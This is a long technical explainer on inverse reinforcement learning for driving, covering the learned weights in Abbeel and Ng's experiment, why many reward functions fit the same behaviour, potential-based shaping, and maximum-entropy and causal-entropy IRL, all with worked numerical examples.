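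The two styles left out of the table above have the same counts, but with two of them swapped. The expert in style 3 spends 847 samples in the right lane, 349 off the road on the right and 4 in the middle lane. In style 4 the figures are 349, 847 and 4. Two separate drives are unlikely to match this way, so one row may be a mistake. Abbeel and Ng don't comment on it.

### Reading the weights

Abbeel and Ng cite the weights for the nice style as an example that makes sense. Collisions and leaving the road have negative weights, and the right lane has the largest positive one. But the driver was also supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, and those two weights differ by only 0.0001. The penalty for leaving the road on the left is about twelve times as large as the penalty for leaving it on the right, though the instruction did not distinguish between the two sides.

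The trade-offs between features also look doubtful. Moving from the right lane to the roadside lowers the reward by 0.0318 + 0.0035 = 0.0353 per sample, and a collision lowers it by 0.0767. With these weights, driving off the road to avoid one sample in collision is worthwhile for at most about two samples. A driver who puts avoiding collisions first would surely accept more. The distance features might make up the difference, but the paper prints only six of the 15 weights, and the missing nine all concern distance.

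The middle-lane style is the easiest to check, because the driver did only one thing. As expected, the middle lane has a large positive weight. The left lane has a weight of −0.2765, the right lane −0.5099, and leaving the road −0.0154. If these weights were preferences, the driver would dislike the right lane nearly twice as much as the left and would much rather leave the road than use either.

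The recording can't support any of this, because all 1,200 samples are in the middle lane. If the driver was doing what they liked best, the samples show that they preferred the middle lane to the four alternatives, but not how they ranked those four. A car that starts in the middle lane would still do best to stay there if the weights of the left and right lanes were swapped or both set to −0.4.

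In both versions of the algorithm, the weight vector points from a mixture of the algorithm's earlier policies towards the expert. When the expert never uses a lane, the lane's weight is therefore minus the mixture's share of time in that lane, multiplied by a positive scale factor. The right lane's weight is 1.8 times the left lane's because the mixture spent 1.8 times as long there. The off-road weights are close to zero because the mixture rarely left the road. A different starting policy could have produced a different mixture and reversed the order of the two lanes' weights.

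The paper's figures support this. Every policy's five lane shares add up to 1, so the difference between two sets of shares must add up to 0. The lane weights add up to 0 in all five styles, to within rounding. For the middle-lane style, −0.0108 − 0.2765 + 0.8126 − 0.5099 − 0.0154 = 0. If these weights are unscaled, as they are in the projection method, they also show that the mixture spends 51% of the time in the right lane, 28% in the left, 19% in the middle and under 3% off the road. Abbeel and Ng don't say which version of the algorithm they used for the driving experiment.

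The same explanation covers the slightly positive weight on collisions, +0.0094. The driver ignored other cars and happened to hit them a little more often than the mixture did. A driver who disliked collisions could have produced the same recording. With the nine missing weights set to zero, a sample in the middle lane earns 0.8126 and the best alternative earns −0.0108, so swerving could increase the reward only if the penalty for a collision were more than 0.82 per sample. Even the plus sign is hard to interpret, because whether the reward draws the car towards a collision depends on how a distance of 0 scores relative to a distance of one car length, and that weight is among those missing.

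The weights for the nasty style have a similar artefact. The driver never left the road on either side, yet the weight for leaving it is −0.1098 on the left and −0.0056 on the right.

None of this affects the copied driving, but it would matter to anyone who reused the reward, because a learned reward is supposed to transfer to new conditions. If roadworks closed the middle lane, for example, the middle-lane weights would rank driving off the road on the left above using either open lane, again leaving distance aside.

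The weights in the table are also partly accidental, because they are the ones that generated a policy chosen by inspection. Someone who preferred the policy from another round would have reported different weights for the same driver.

### One recording instead of 19,200

The experiment used one demonstration per style, far fewer than the roughly 19,200 that are sufficient for 15 features under the theorem. With a single demonstration and the same 95% confidence, the formula gives an error bound of 13.9, on a scale where no two policies can differ by more than 1. The bound is informative only with at least 192 demonstrations, so it can't explain why the experiment worked.

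A more likely explanation is that two minutes of steady driving include many encounters with other cars, so averaging over time within one recording partly substitutes for averaging over many recordings. If all 1,200 samples were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put every feature's share within about five percentage points of its true value, with 95% confidence. But samples a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the real uncertainty is larger. The nice driver spent 6.6% of the time off the road, which is 7.9 seconds, or perhaps a few swerves. Another two minutes of driving in the same style might easily have contained twice as many swerves or none.

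More recordings would make that figure more reliable. They wouldn't help with the unused lanes in the middle-lane style, because even a hundred hours of driving in the middle lane would include no time in the left or right lane.

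## Why many reward functions explain the same driving

The problem extends beyond the weights of the unused lanes. Even if an engineer knew the driver's complete policy, which is the action the driver would take in every possible situation, the engineer could not work out the reward from it, because infinitely many reward functions fit any complete policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes exactly which ones do.

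### Ng and Russell's condition

Assume a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the state. In each state, call the driver's own action a₁. The driver's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every state.

R is the list of rewards, one per state. P_a₁ is a table with one row per state, giving the chance of each next state if the driver takes their own action. P_a is the same table for the alternative action, and I is the identity matrix. Solving the Bellman equation, V = R + γP_a₁V, gives V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R, the value of every state under the driver's policy. Multiplying V by P_a₁ − P_a gives the average value of the next state after the driver's action minus the average after the alternative. The condition requires that no single departure from the policy leads to a higher value on average, and if no single departure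 helps, no series of them does either. The current reward doesn't appear in the comparison because the driver collects it whichever action they take, as a short proof in Oh's course slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows.

The truck example can be cut down to two states, behind the trucks and in the left lane, without the second of hard braking. The driver always tries to pull out, succeeds with probability 0.8, and then stays in the left lane. The alternatives are to stay behind the trucks or to drop back behind them. With γ = 0.9, the left lane has a value of 10 R_left, and the position behind the trucks has a value of 1.22 R_trucks + 8.78 R_left. The condition gives two inequalities:

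0.98 × (R_left − R_trucks) ≥ 0 and 1.22 × (R_left − R_trucks) ≥ 0.

Both reduce to R_left ≥ R_trucks, and the complete policy adds no other constraint. The earlier scores of 0.33 and 0.23 satisfy this inequality, but so do 100 and −5, or 0 and 0.

The all-zero reward satisfies the condition for any driver on any road because it makes the left side zero, so more observation can't rule it out. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an indifferent driver may drive exactly as a careful driver would. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore misjudge the careful driver as indifferent. Their definition of success accepts any answer when the driver is indifferent.

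### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell chose one reward from the set with two rules of thumb, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. One is to prefer rewards under which the driver's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin. Since doubling the reward doubles the margin, this also needs a limit on the size of each reward. The other is to prefer small rewards, with a penalty that pushes most of them to exactly zero. Together they give a linear programme, which a computer solves quickly:

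maximise Σ_s (margin in state s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|, with every |R(s)| ≤ R_max.

In the two-state example, the margins add up to 2.2 × (R_left − R_trucks). If R_max is 1, the programme returns +1 for the left lane and −1 for the position behind the trucks when λ is below 2.2, and zero for both when λ is above 2.2. R_max sets the size of the rewards, and λ determines whether they are nonzero. The programme therefore returns the same rewards for a driver with true scores of 0.33 and 0.23, who is fairly content behind the trucks, as for one who strongly dislikes being there.

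The rules express the engineer's preferences about explanations. A wide margin suits someone who believes that drivers' decisions are clear-cut, and a penalty suits someone who believes that drivers care about few things. Either belief may be reasonable, but the driving doesn't support it over the alternatives. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats a criticism from 2010 that margin methods require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed amount. That requirement is a poor fit for motorway driving, where many decisions are close.

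Amin and Singh tested the combined rule on simulated agents in a 10 × 10 maze where one square was worth 10 points, five squares were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They gave the rule the agent's complete policy and tried 100 random mazes with a range of penalties. Even with the best combination of maze and penalty, the inferred reward was off by more than 5 points on at least one square.

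The problem persists in current work. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which learns from several imperfect drivers, notes that a linear-programming solver may still return a constant reward, depending on the objective or how the solver breaks ties. To avoid this, it names a baseline policy that is much worse than the demonstrators and chooses the reward that best separates them from it. The baseline adds information if the engineer knows it is worse, but the method also allows the engineer to assume this, in which case the choice of reward is again a preference.

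### Constants and units

If driving goes on forever, adding the same number to the reward in every state doesn't change any decision. For example, with γ = 0.9, an extra 0.1 per second adds 1.0 to the value of every policy. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change any decision either, which Amin and Singh compare to counting money in dollars or cents.

They treat both as differences of notation and remove them by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by the range. The scores from the truck example, 0.23 behind the trucks, 0.33 in the left lane and −0.10 while braking, become 0.77, 1 and 0. Two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment if and only if they reduce to the same list. In the two-state example, the only lists left are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), so differences of notation accounted for nearly all of the ambiguity. A third state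 adds a middle number to find, which here measures how bad hard braking is compared with sitting behind trucks.

According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity choice, adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If one route reaches the exit in 60 seconds and another in 80, and later rewards aren't discounted, an extra 0.1 per second adds two more points to the slower route than to the faster one, which may be enough to make the car choose it. A negative constant is worse in simulators that end a run at the first collision, because crashing early reduces the total penalty.

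### Bonuses that cancel out

Potential-based shaping is harder to spot because it can change every reward by a different amount. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Whenever the car moves from s to s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Let γ be 0.9 and let a car overtake the trucks in three steps. The potentials here are arbitrary: 1 behind the trucks, 2 beside them in the left lane, 4 in the left lane past the trucks, and 3 back in the right lane in front of them.

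| Step | Bonus | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pull out beside the trucks | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.800 |
| Pass them | 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 | 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.440 |
| Return to the right lane | 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3 | 0.81 × (−1.3) = −1.053 |
| Total | | 1.187 |

The potentials in the middle cancel when the sum is written out:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀ = 0.729 × 3 − 1 = 1.187.

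This is a telescoping sum, so only the first and last potentials remain, and discounting shrinks the last one towards zero as the trip continues. A car that stays in front of the trucks loses 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 per second from then on, which comes to −2.187 after discounting and brings the overall total to −1. A car that never overtakes loses 0.1 per second forever, which also comes to −1 after discounting. The total reward of every trip that starts behind the trucks changes by the same amount, −Φ₀, so the best decision stays the same.

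Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from positive linear transformations, any other change to the reward may lead to worse policies unless one knows more about the environment. Designers use shaping to guide a learning program with extra rewards. In IRL, the same theorem means that if one reward explains the driving, so does every reward made by shaping it with a potential function Φ.

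A constant potential of −10 adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to the reward at every step except the last. The potential has to be zero where a trip ends, so the last step adds 10 instead, which makes up for the per-step rewards that a shorter trip misses. Adding 1 to every step, including the last, leaves out this correction, so it can distort decisions about when to arrive.

Linear driving rewards are also open to shaping if the features include both a quantity and its rate of change. Take speed v and the speed gained during the step, v′ − v, and let the potential be c × v. The bonus is then

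0.9 × c × v′ − c × v = 0.9c × (v′ − v) − 0.1c × v.

So the engineer can lower the weight on speed by 0.1c and raise the weight on speed gained by 0.9c without changing which driving is best. With c = 4, weights of 0.4 on speed and 0 on speed gained become 0 and 3.6. Nobody could tell from recordings of the two drivers which one enjoys being fast and which one only enjoys speeding up.

### Features that move together

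Because lane indicators always add up to 1, adding the same number to all of their weights only adds a constant to the reward. For example, adding 0.6 to all five position weights of the 2004 middle-lane style makes them all positive but leaves the car's behaviour unchanged. Only the differences between lane weights can therefore carry information, not the sign of any single weight.

Other features can be correlated because of the car or the road. Suppose that lane changes are the only source of jerk on a trip and that each one adds 0.2 to the jerk total. Then a weight of −0.1 on lane changes and zero on jerk gives the same reward as a weight of zero on lane changes and −0.5 on jerk, because both lower the reward by 0.1 per lane change.

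*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for this. It uses a table with a row for every possible trip and a column for every combination of state and action, where each entry counts how often the trip includes that combination. If trips aren't discounted and the total reward of every trip is known, the individual rewards can be worked out as long as no column is a weighted sum of the others. The same test works for features, with one column for each feature's total. In the example above, the jerk column is 0.2 times the lane-change column, so the test fails. More trips by the same car on the same roads would only add rows with the same ratio.

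### Situations the driver never meets

A driver recorded only on motorways never meets a pedestrian at a crossing, so the recording is consistent with any weight the reward function gives to pedestrians. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that recorded trajectories do not constrain the reward at all in states the driver could not have reached.

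If the driver could have gone somewhere but chose not to, that choice puts an upper limit on the reward there but no lower limit. Someone who never drives on the verge might dislike it a little or a lot, but can't like it so much that leaving the road would have been worthwhile. Driving without crashes shows that a crash is bad enough to avoid, but not how bad it is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity for drivers whose choices are partly random. Even perfect data can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping or in places the driver never goes.

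Risks that the driver accepts set an upper limit on their penalties. In the original truck example, with the other scores fixed, pulling out remains the better choice as long as the one second of hard braking scores above −3.77. The driver's decision therefore rules out a penalty larger than 3.77, but it fits a penalty of 0.1 as well as a penalty of 3.

### Choices the road never offers

In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller one that the agent collects whenever a shortest path to x passes through it. Both explanations fit the agent's complete policy in that maze. The value of y becomes apparent only when the walls are changed. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

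The same difficulty arises with a commuter who takes the motorway every morning. The driver may like motorways, or may put up with them because the other route is 20 minutes longer. These explanations differ in what the driver wants, not just in notation, because they predict different behaviour if a faster back road opens. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, since a different experiment can resolve it.

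### The cone of consistent weights

With a linear reward, all of these ambiguities have a common geometry. Weights w make the expert optimal if no policy scores higher:

w·(μ_E − μ(π)) ≥ 0 for every policy π.

Each policy contributes one inequality, which rules out half of the weight space. If two sets of weights satisfy all the inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The remaining weights therefore form a cone with its tip at zero.

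The earlier worked example describes each policy by its share of time in the right lane and its share in collision: P0 = (0.2, 0.3), A = (1.0, 0.1) and B = (0.5, 0.0). This time the expert drives B. Comparing B with P0 gives 0.3w₁ − 0.3w₂ ≥ 0, so w₁ must be at least w₂. Comparing B with A gives −0.5w₁ − 0.1w₂ ≥ 0, so w₂ must be at most −5w₁. If the collision weight w₂ is set to −1 to fix the scale, the right-lane weight w₁ can be anything from −1 to 0.2.

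That range includes a driver who likes the right lane, one who doesn't care about lanes and one who dislikes the right lane. We can tell them apart on a road where the right lane is empty, so that a car can stay in it without ever colliding. This road adds the policy C = (1.0, 0.0).

| Weights (right lane, collision) | P0 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −1) | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
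| (0, −1) | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| (−0.5, −1) | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

On the old road, B is the best policy in every row. On the new road, a car with weights (0.1, −1) moves to the empty lane, a car with (0, −1) does equally well either way, and a car with (−0.5, −1) keeps following B. No data from the old road can narrow the range of possible weights, but watching the driver on the new road would.

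The margin rule doesn't solve this problem. Among weights of length 1, the pair that puts B furthest ahead of both P0 and A is about (−0.24, −0.97), or (−0.25, −1) when rescaled. Suppose the driver's true weights are (0.1, −1). The rule then gives the right lane a small negative weight instead of a small positive one, and the car avoids an empty lane that the driver would have used. This happens because the rule picks a weight well inside the allowed range, while the driver's own weight is closer to one end.

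### A driver whom no weights fit

B is a corner of the region that the three policies and their mixtures can reach, and a wide cone of reward weights can explain the driving of an expert at a corner. The expert in the earlier example is halfway along the edge between A and B, so only weights in the direction (0.2, −1) can explain its driving.

If the expert lies strictly inside the region, only zero weights satisfy every comparison. Suppose the expert's shares are (0.6, 0.1). The comparison with A requires −0.4w₁ ≥ 0, so w₁ can't be positive. The comparison with P0 requires w₂ ≤ 2w₁, so w₂ can't be positive either. But the comparison with B requires w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, so both must be zero. The same is true of any expert inside the region because, whichever direction nonzero weights point in, some policy lies further in that direction than the expert does.

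Real drivers probably end up inside the region most of the time. They get distracted, misjudge gaps, change their minds and care about things that the features leave out. Exact optimality is therefore an awkward assumption. It leaves too many possible rewards when a driver behaves perfectly, and otherwise the only reward left is a useless one. Course slides from Brown University (2024) address this in larger problems by replacing the strict inequalities with a penalty for violating them. The inferred reward then depends on the form of the penalty as well as on the driving. Probabilistic models of the driver handle mistakes in a more principled way, although the ambiguity from shaping remains.

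### Grouping rewards by what the data can separate

Much recent theory is about which rewards a given kind of data can distinguish, rather than how to find the single correct one. The basic argument, given in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), is that if two rewards produce the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, the data are statistically identical and no estimation method can tell the rewards apart. Using a better algorithm or collecting data from a larger fleet therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

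Skalse and colleagues generalise this by defining f(R) as the data that a driver with reward R would produce, given unlimited recording. Two rewards belong to the same group if f is the same for both. Every possible reward falls into exactly one group, and the best that any algorithm can do is find the right group. If a driver who is indifferent between two actions sometimes takes each, the two-state truck example has three groups: rewards that favour the left lane, rewards that favour the position behind the trucks, and rewards that rank them equally.

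Rewards can also be grouped by g(R), which is whatever the engineer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy for a certain road. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. The three groups above are enough to find the best policy on the same road, but not to find how long a detour the driver would accept to avoid the trucks, because rewards in the same group give different detour lengths.

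*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) applies this scheme to the most common models of how a driver's actions follow from a reward. It analyzes the models rather than particular algorithms, so the limits it derives hold for every algorithm that assumes one of them. If the driver always takes the best action, the group of reward functions that explain the same driving is very large. One can choose any value for each state, set the rewards so that the driver's actions exactly achieve these values, and give every other action any reward low enough that it achieves less. Shaping produces only some of these reward functions.

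Skalse and colleagues also prove that if the chances of each outcome change, a reward that fits the old data can produce any average reward in the situations affected. In the truck example, suppose an attempt to pull out scores 0.33 if it succeeds and −0.10 if it fails with hard braking. At an 80% chance of success, the average is 0.244. Scores of 0.18 for success and 0.50 for failure have the same average, so they lead to the same driving on this road. On a road where only 20% of attempts succeed, the original scores average −0.014 and the altered ones 0.436, and a car with the altered scores would favor attempts that are likely to fail.

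The result depends on rewards that can score each outcome of each action separately, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A linear reward with a few features is less flexible. If jerk has one weight everywhere, the learned reward can't favor hard braking in failed merges while penalizing it elsewhere. Using few features therefore greatly reduces the ambiguity, provided they are the right ones.

### When the ambiguity matters

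The ambiguity is mostly harmless when the goal is to copy a driver on the same roads in the same car, which is why Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't require finding the true reward. Skalse and Abate agree that imitation doesn't require inferring the true preferences.

Even here, the car has to find the best policy, and Skalse and colleagues caution that real learning programs may not, so the ranking of the other policies matters too. In the table above, B is best on the old road under both (0.1, −1) and (−0.5, −1). If the planner fails to find B, however, it chooses A under the first pair of weights, with the car in collision 10% of the time, and P0 under the second, with the car in collision 30% of the time.

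The choice of weights can decide what the car does on new roads, as the empty right lane shows, and it can do the same in a new vehicle. Suppose two rewards describe the old car's driver perfectly, one with a weight of −0.1 on each lane change and the other with −0.5 on jerk. If the new car steers so smoothly that lane changes no longer cause jerk, the first reward still discourages weaving through traffic, but the second no longer penalizes it.

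A safety review is the most demanding use, because the reviewer reads the weights themselves. Skalse and colleagues recommend describing the ambiguity that the data leave, rather than following the usual practice of adding assumptions until one reward remains. A reviewer can do this by looking for statements that hold for every set of weights consistent with the data. For the expert who drove B, every such set except all zeros puts a negative weight on collisions, and any liking for the right lane is at most a fifth as strong as the dislike of collisions. The reviewer can rely on both statements, but not on any claim that this driver likes or dislikes the right lane. Kim and colleagues therefore go a little too far in arguing that IRL gives no meaningful understanding of a person when very different rewards explain their behaviour equally well.

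## How maximum entropy chooses among rewards

Matching a driver's feature totals determines neither the reward nor the driving itself. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, when it circles on the interstate for 136 miles. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee would still hold, because it concerns only the total score, but the model would be useless for predicting the driver's next trip.

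In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing, of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's features, the one with the most entropy. Entropy, H = −Σ P log P, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The idea is that any other matching distribution would favour some trajectories without a basis in the features.

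### Ten drivers behind a truck

Ten drivers come up behind a truck, and each makes one of three manoeuvres. For each manoeuvre, the engineer measures the speed lost and the jerk, in arbitrary units.

| Manoeuvre | Speed shortfall | Jerk | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the truck | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Overtake gently | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Overtake abruptly | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The average driver has a shortfall of 2.1 and a jerk of 1.0. Suppose at first that the engineer counts only the shortfall. Many distributions then match the average of 2.1, including these four:

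| Stay | Gentle | Abrupt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0% | 58% | 0.68 |
| 27.5% | 72.5% | 0% | 0.59 |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 35.5% | 32.6% | 31.9% | 1.10 |

The method selects the last row because it has the most entropy of any distribution that matches. It describes the ten drivers poorly, since they mostly overtook gently. But the shortfall total contains no evidence that they dislike abrupt manoeuvres, so the selected distribution doesn't reflect such a dislike.

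Once the engineer also counts jerk, only the third row matches both averages, so the entropy rule isn't needed. Real problems have far more possible trajectories than features, so the choice of distribution depends heavily on the entropy rule.

### From entropy to reward weights

Let f(τ) be the list of feature totals along a trajectory τ, and let f̃ be its average over the demonstrations. The task is to maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) under two constraints: the expected features must equal f̃, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The standard technique, Lagrange multipliers, attaches a price to each constraint, here w for the features and ν for the total:

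−Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + w·(Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + ν(Σ P(τ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + ν = 0.

So log P(τ) equals w·f(τ) plus a constant, which means

P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′.

The Lagrange multipliers w serve as reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. This exponential form follows from the matching constraint and the entropy rule alone, without assuming that the driver is pursuing a reward.

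It remains to find w. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

L(w) = w·f̃ − log Z(w),

and its gradient is

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

the demonstrated features minus the features that the current weights predict. If the drivers cause less jerk than predicted, the program lowers the weight on jerk, and it repeats this until the two agree. L has no lesser peaks to get stuck on when the outcomes of actions are certain. At its maximum the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee carries over. Unlike in the 2004 projection method, the difference only adjusts the weights instead of supplying them, so they don't shrink to zero as the match improves.

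For the ten drivers it is easier to work with costs, θ = −w. If both costs start at zero, each manoeuvre has probability 1/3 and the predicted features are 2.0 and 1.67, compared with the actual 2.1 and 1.0. A step of one tenth of the difference changes the costs to −0.01 and 0.067. The shortfall cost has moved the wrong way, but the next step makes it positive, and the sequence converges. In such a small example, algebra gives the answer directly. Twice as many drivers overtook gently as stayed, and six times as many overtook gently as abruptly, so

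4θ₁ − θ₂ = log 2 and 3θ₂ − θ₁ = log 6,

which gives θ₁ ≈ 0.352 for speed shortfall and θ₂ ≈ 0.715 for jerk.

| Manoeuvre | Total cost | exp(−cost) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the truck | 1.760 | 0.172 | 0.30 |
| Overtake gently | 1.067 | 0.344 | 0.60 |
| Overtake abruptly | 2.858 | 0.057 | 0.10 |

A unit of jerk is thus about as bad as two units of shortfall. If the drivers had to be strictly optimal, all the weights would have to be zero, because the drivers' average lies inside the triangle formed by the three manoeuvres. In the probabilistic model, staying behind the truck has a lower reward, so drivers choose it less often.

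### Adding up every trajectory

Z is a sum over all possible trajectories, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the trip. Ziebart and colleagues use two passes over the states to avoid listing every trajectory.

The backward pass computes Z(s), the sum of exp(reward) over all ways of completing the trip from state s. Every such way starts with some action a that leads to a next state s′, so

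Z(s) = Σ_a exp(r(s,a)) Z(s′).

The program sets Z to 1 at the destination and works backwards. The probability of action a in state s is then exp(r(s,a)) Z(s′) / Z(s). The forward pass places the car at its starting point with probability 1 and moves that probability forward one step at a time according to the action probabilities. The total probability that passes through each state is its expected number of visits. Multiplying each state's features by its expected visits and summing over states gives the expected features for the gradient. The work in each pass grows with the number of states and steps but not with the number of routes.

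Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share the first turn. Z is twice as large after the shared turn as after the other turn, so the car takes the shared turn with probability 2/3, and each route has probability 1/3. Earlier probabilistic models scored each turn by the best route that follows it, so they would give each turn probability 1/2. The route that doesn't share its first turn would then have probability 1/2, and the other two 1/4 each. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a defect, because routes with the same reward get different probabilities, and the best route may not be the most likely one.

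The maximum entropy rule also has an odd consequence. If a road authority splits one of two equally good roads into two nearly identical carriageways, the model's predicted share of drivers going that way rises from one half to two thirds, though few real drivers would switch roads because of the split. The result depends on what counts as a separate trajectory, which the engineer decides.

The sum can also be infinite. Suppose every junction offers two ways on, each with a reward of −c. The number of routes then doubles at each junction, while each route's contribution is multiplied by exp(−c). If routes can be arbitrarily long, the sum converges only if c is above log 2, or about 0.69.

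Taking logarithms, with V(s) = log Z(s), turns the backward pass into

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(r(s,a) + V(s′)).

This is the Bellman equation with the maximum over actions replaced by a "soft" maximum. For the ten drivers, V is −0.556, which is higher than the best manoeuvre's score of −1.067. V is the sum of the average manoeuvre score, −1.454, and the entropy of the choice, 0.898. In effect, the model's driver receives the reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe the bonus as a way to treat a person's suboptimal actions as random mistakes. They consider it "(somewhat) justified" to read the multipliers as reward weights because of the resemblance to the Bellman equation.

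### Why random traffic needs a different entropy

So far, each action has had only one possible outcome. In traffic, a driver can choose to pull out, but another person decides whether the gap stays open. The 2008 method handles chance by multiplying exp(w·f) by the probability of the random events along the trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues present this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

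Merging isn't such a case. Suppose staying in lane has a total reward of 0, and pulling out has a reward of 2 if the gap stays open and −10 if it closes, with equal chances. The average for pulling out is −4, so a sensible driver rarely tries it. The path formula gives these weights:

- staying: exp(0) = 1
- pulling out into a gap that stays open: 0.5 × exp(2) = 3.69
- pulling out into a gap that closes: 0.5 × exp(−10) = 0.00002

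It therefore predicts that 79% of drivers pull out and that the gap almost never closes on them, which is impossible when half of all gaps close. Gleave and Toyer explain that the formula treats the driver as able to choose a lucky outcome in return for a reward penalty, which is only log 2, or 0.69 units, for an outcome with probability 0.5.

The mistake also distorts the learned reward. Suppose cautious drivers pull out 1.8% of the time, and an algorithm is given the −10 but has to learn the reward for a successful merge. The path formula has to set that reward to about −4, instead of its true value of +2, to match how rarely these drivers merge successfully.

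*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) fixed this by changing which entropy the method maximises. The entropy of whole trajectories has two parts, one from the driver's choices and one from the traffic. Maximising the total favours actions with uncertain outcomes, because these add what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* calls "bonus entropy". *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) makes the same point in terms of policies, noting that there may be no policy that can produce the distribution with the most path entropy in the given environment.

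Causal entropy counts only the driver's part. It adds up the entropy of each action given what the driver knows at that moment, and what happens later can't influence the choice. The solution, for a noise level of one, is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)),
Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)],
V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a).

The expectation E averages over the traffic before the exponential is applied, so a bad outcome lowers the expected reward in proportion to its probability and its severity. In the merging example, pulling out now has probability exp(−4)/(1 + exp(−4)), or 1.8%. If every outcome is certain, the two methods agree. The gradient is still the demonstrated features minus the expected features.

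The 2010 paper also proves that, among all ways of predicting actions from the same features and traffic model, this policy has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log-loss. This is probably the best argument for the entropy rule, but it concerns how well the policy predicts behaviour, not whether the reward is right.

Ziebart and colleagues generated five deliberately imperfect demonstrations of a simulated helicopter hovering, each 100 steps long. A margin method did badly because no cost function made those flights optimal. A controller that used the cost learned by the causal-entropy method did at least as well as the demonstrations under the original cost, and often better. More recently, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the maximum-entropy method to models of very large populations of interacting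 agents.

### One distribution, many rewards

Ziebart and colleagues wrote that their approach "cleanly resolves ambiguities" in earlier methods. It does resolve the ambiguity about behaviour, because only one distribution has the most entropy among those that match the features, but it doesn't always resolve the ambiguity about the reward.

The truck example shows this if we enter the speed shortfall twice, with costs θ₁ₐ and θ₁ᵦ. Staying behind the truck then has features (5, 5, 0), overtaking gently has (1, 1, 1) and overtaking abruptly has (0, 0, 4). Every probability depends on these two costs only through their sum, which has to be 0.352. Costs of 0.352 and 0, 0.176 and 0.176, or 10.352 and −10 all give the same likelihood.

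In practice, the copies would be two features that vary together, like lane changes and jerk. Another pair might be how far the car's speed falls below the speed limit and how far it falls below the speed of surrounding traffic. If the recordings come from roads where traffic moves at the limit, these two features are identical. In a slow queue they differ, and a car penalized only for the first would keep looking for a way to pass, while one penalized only for the second would wait. In general, the weights are unique only if no weighted sum of the features has the same total on every possible trajectory between the same start and end.

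If the reward can be any function of state and action, the ambiguity is much larger. Taking the logarithm of the causal-entropy policy gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting for Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

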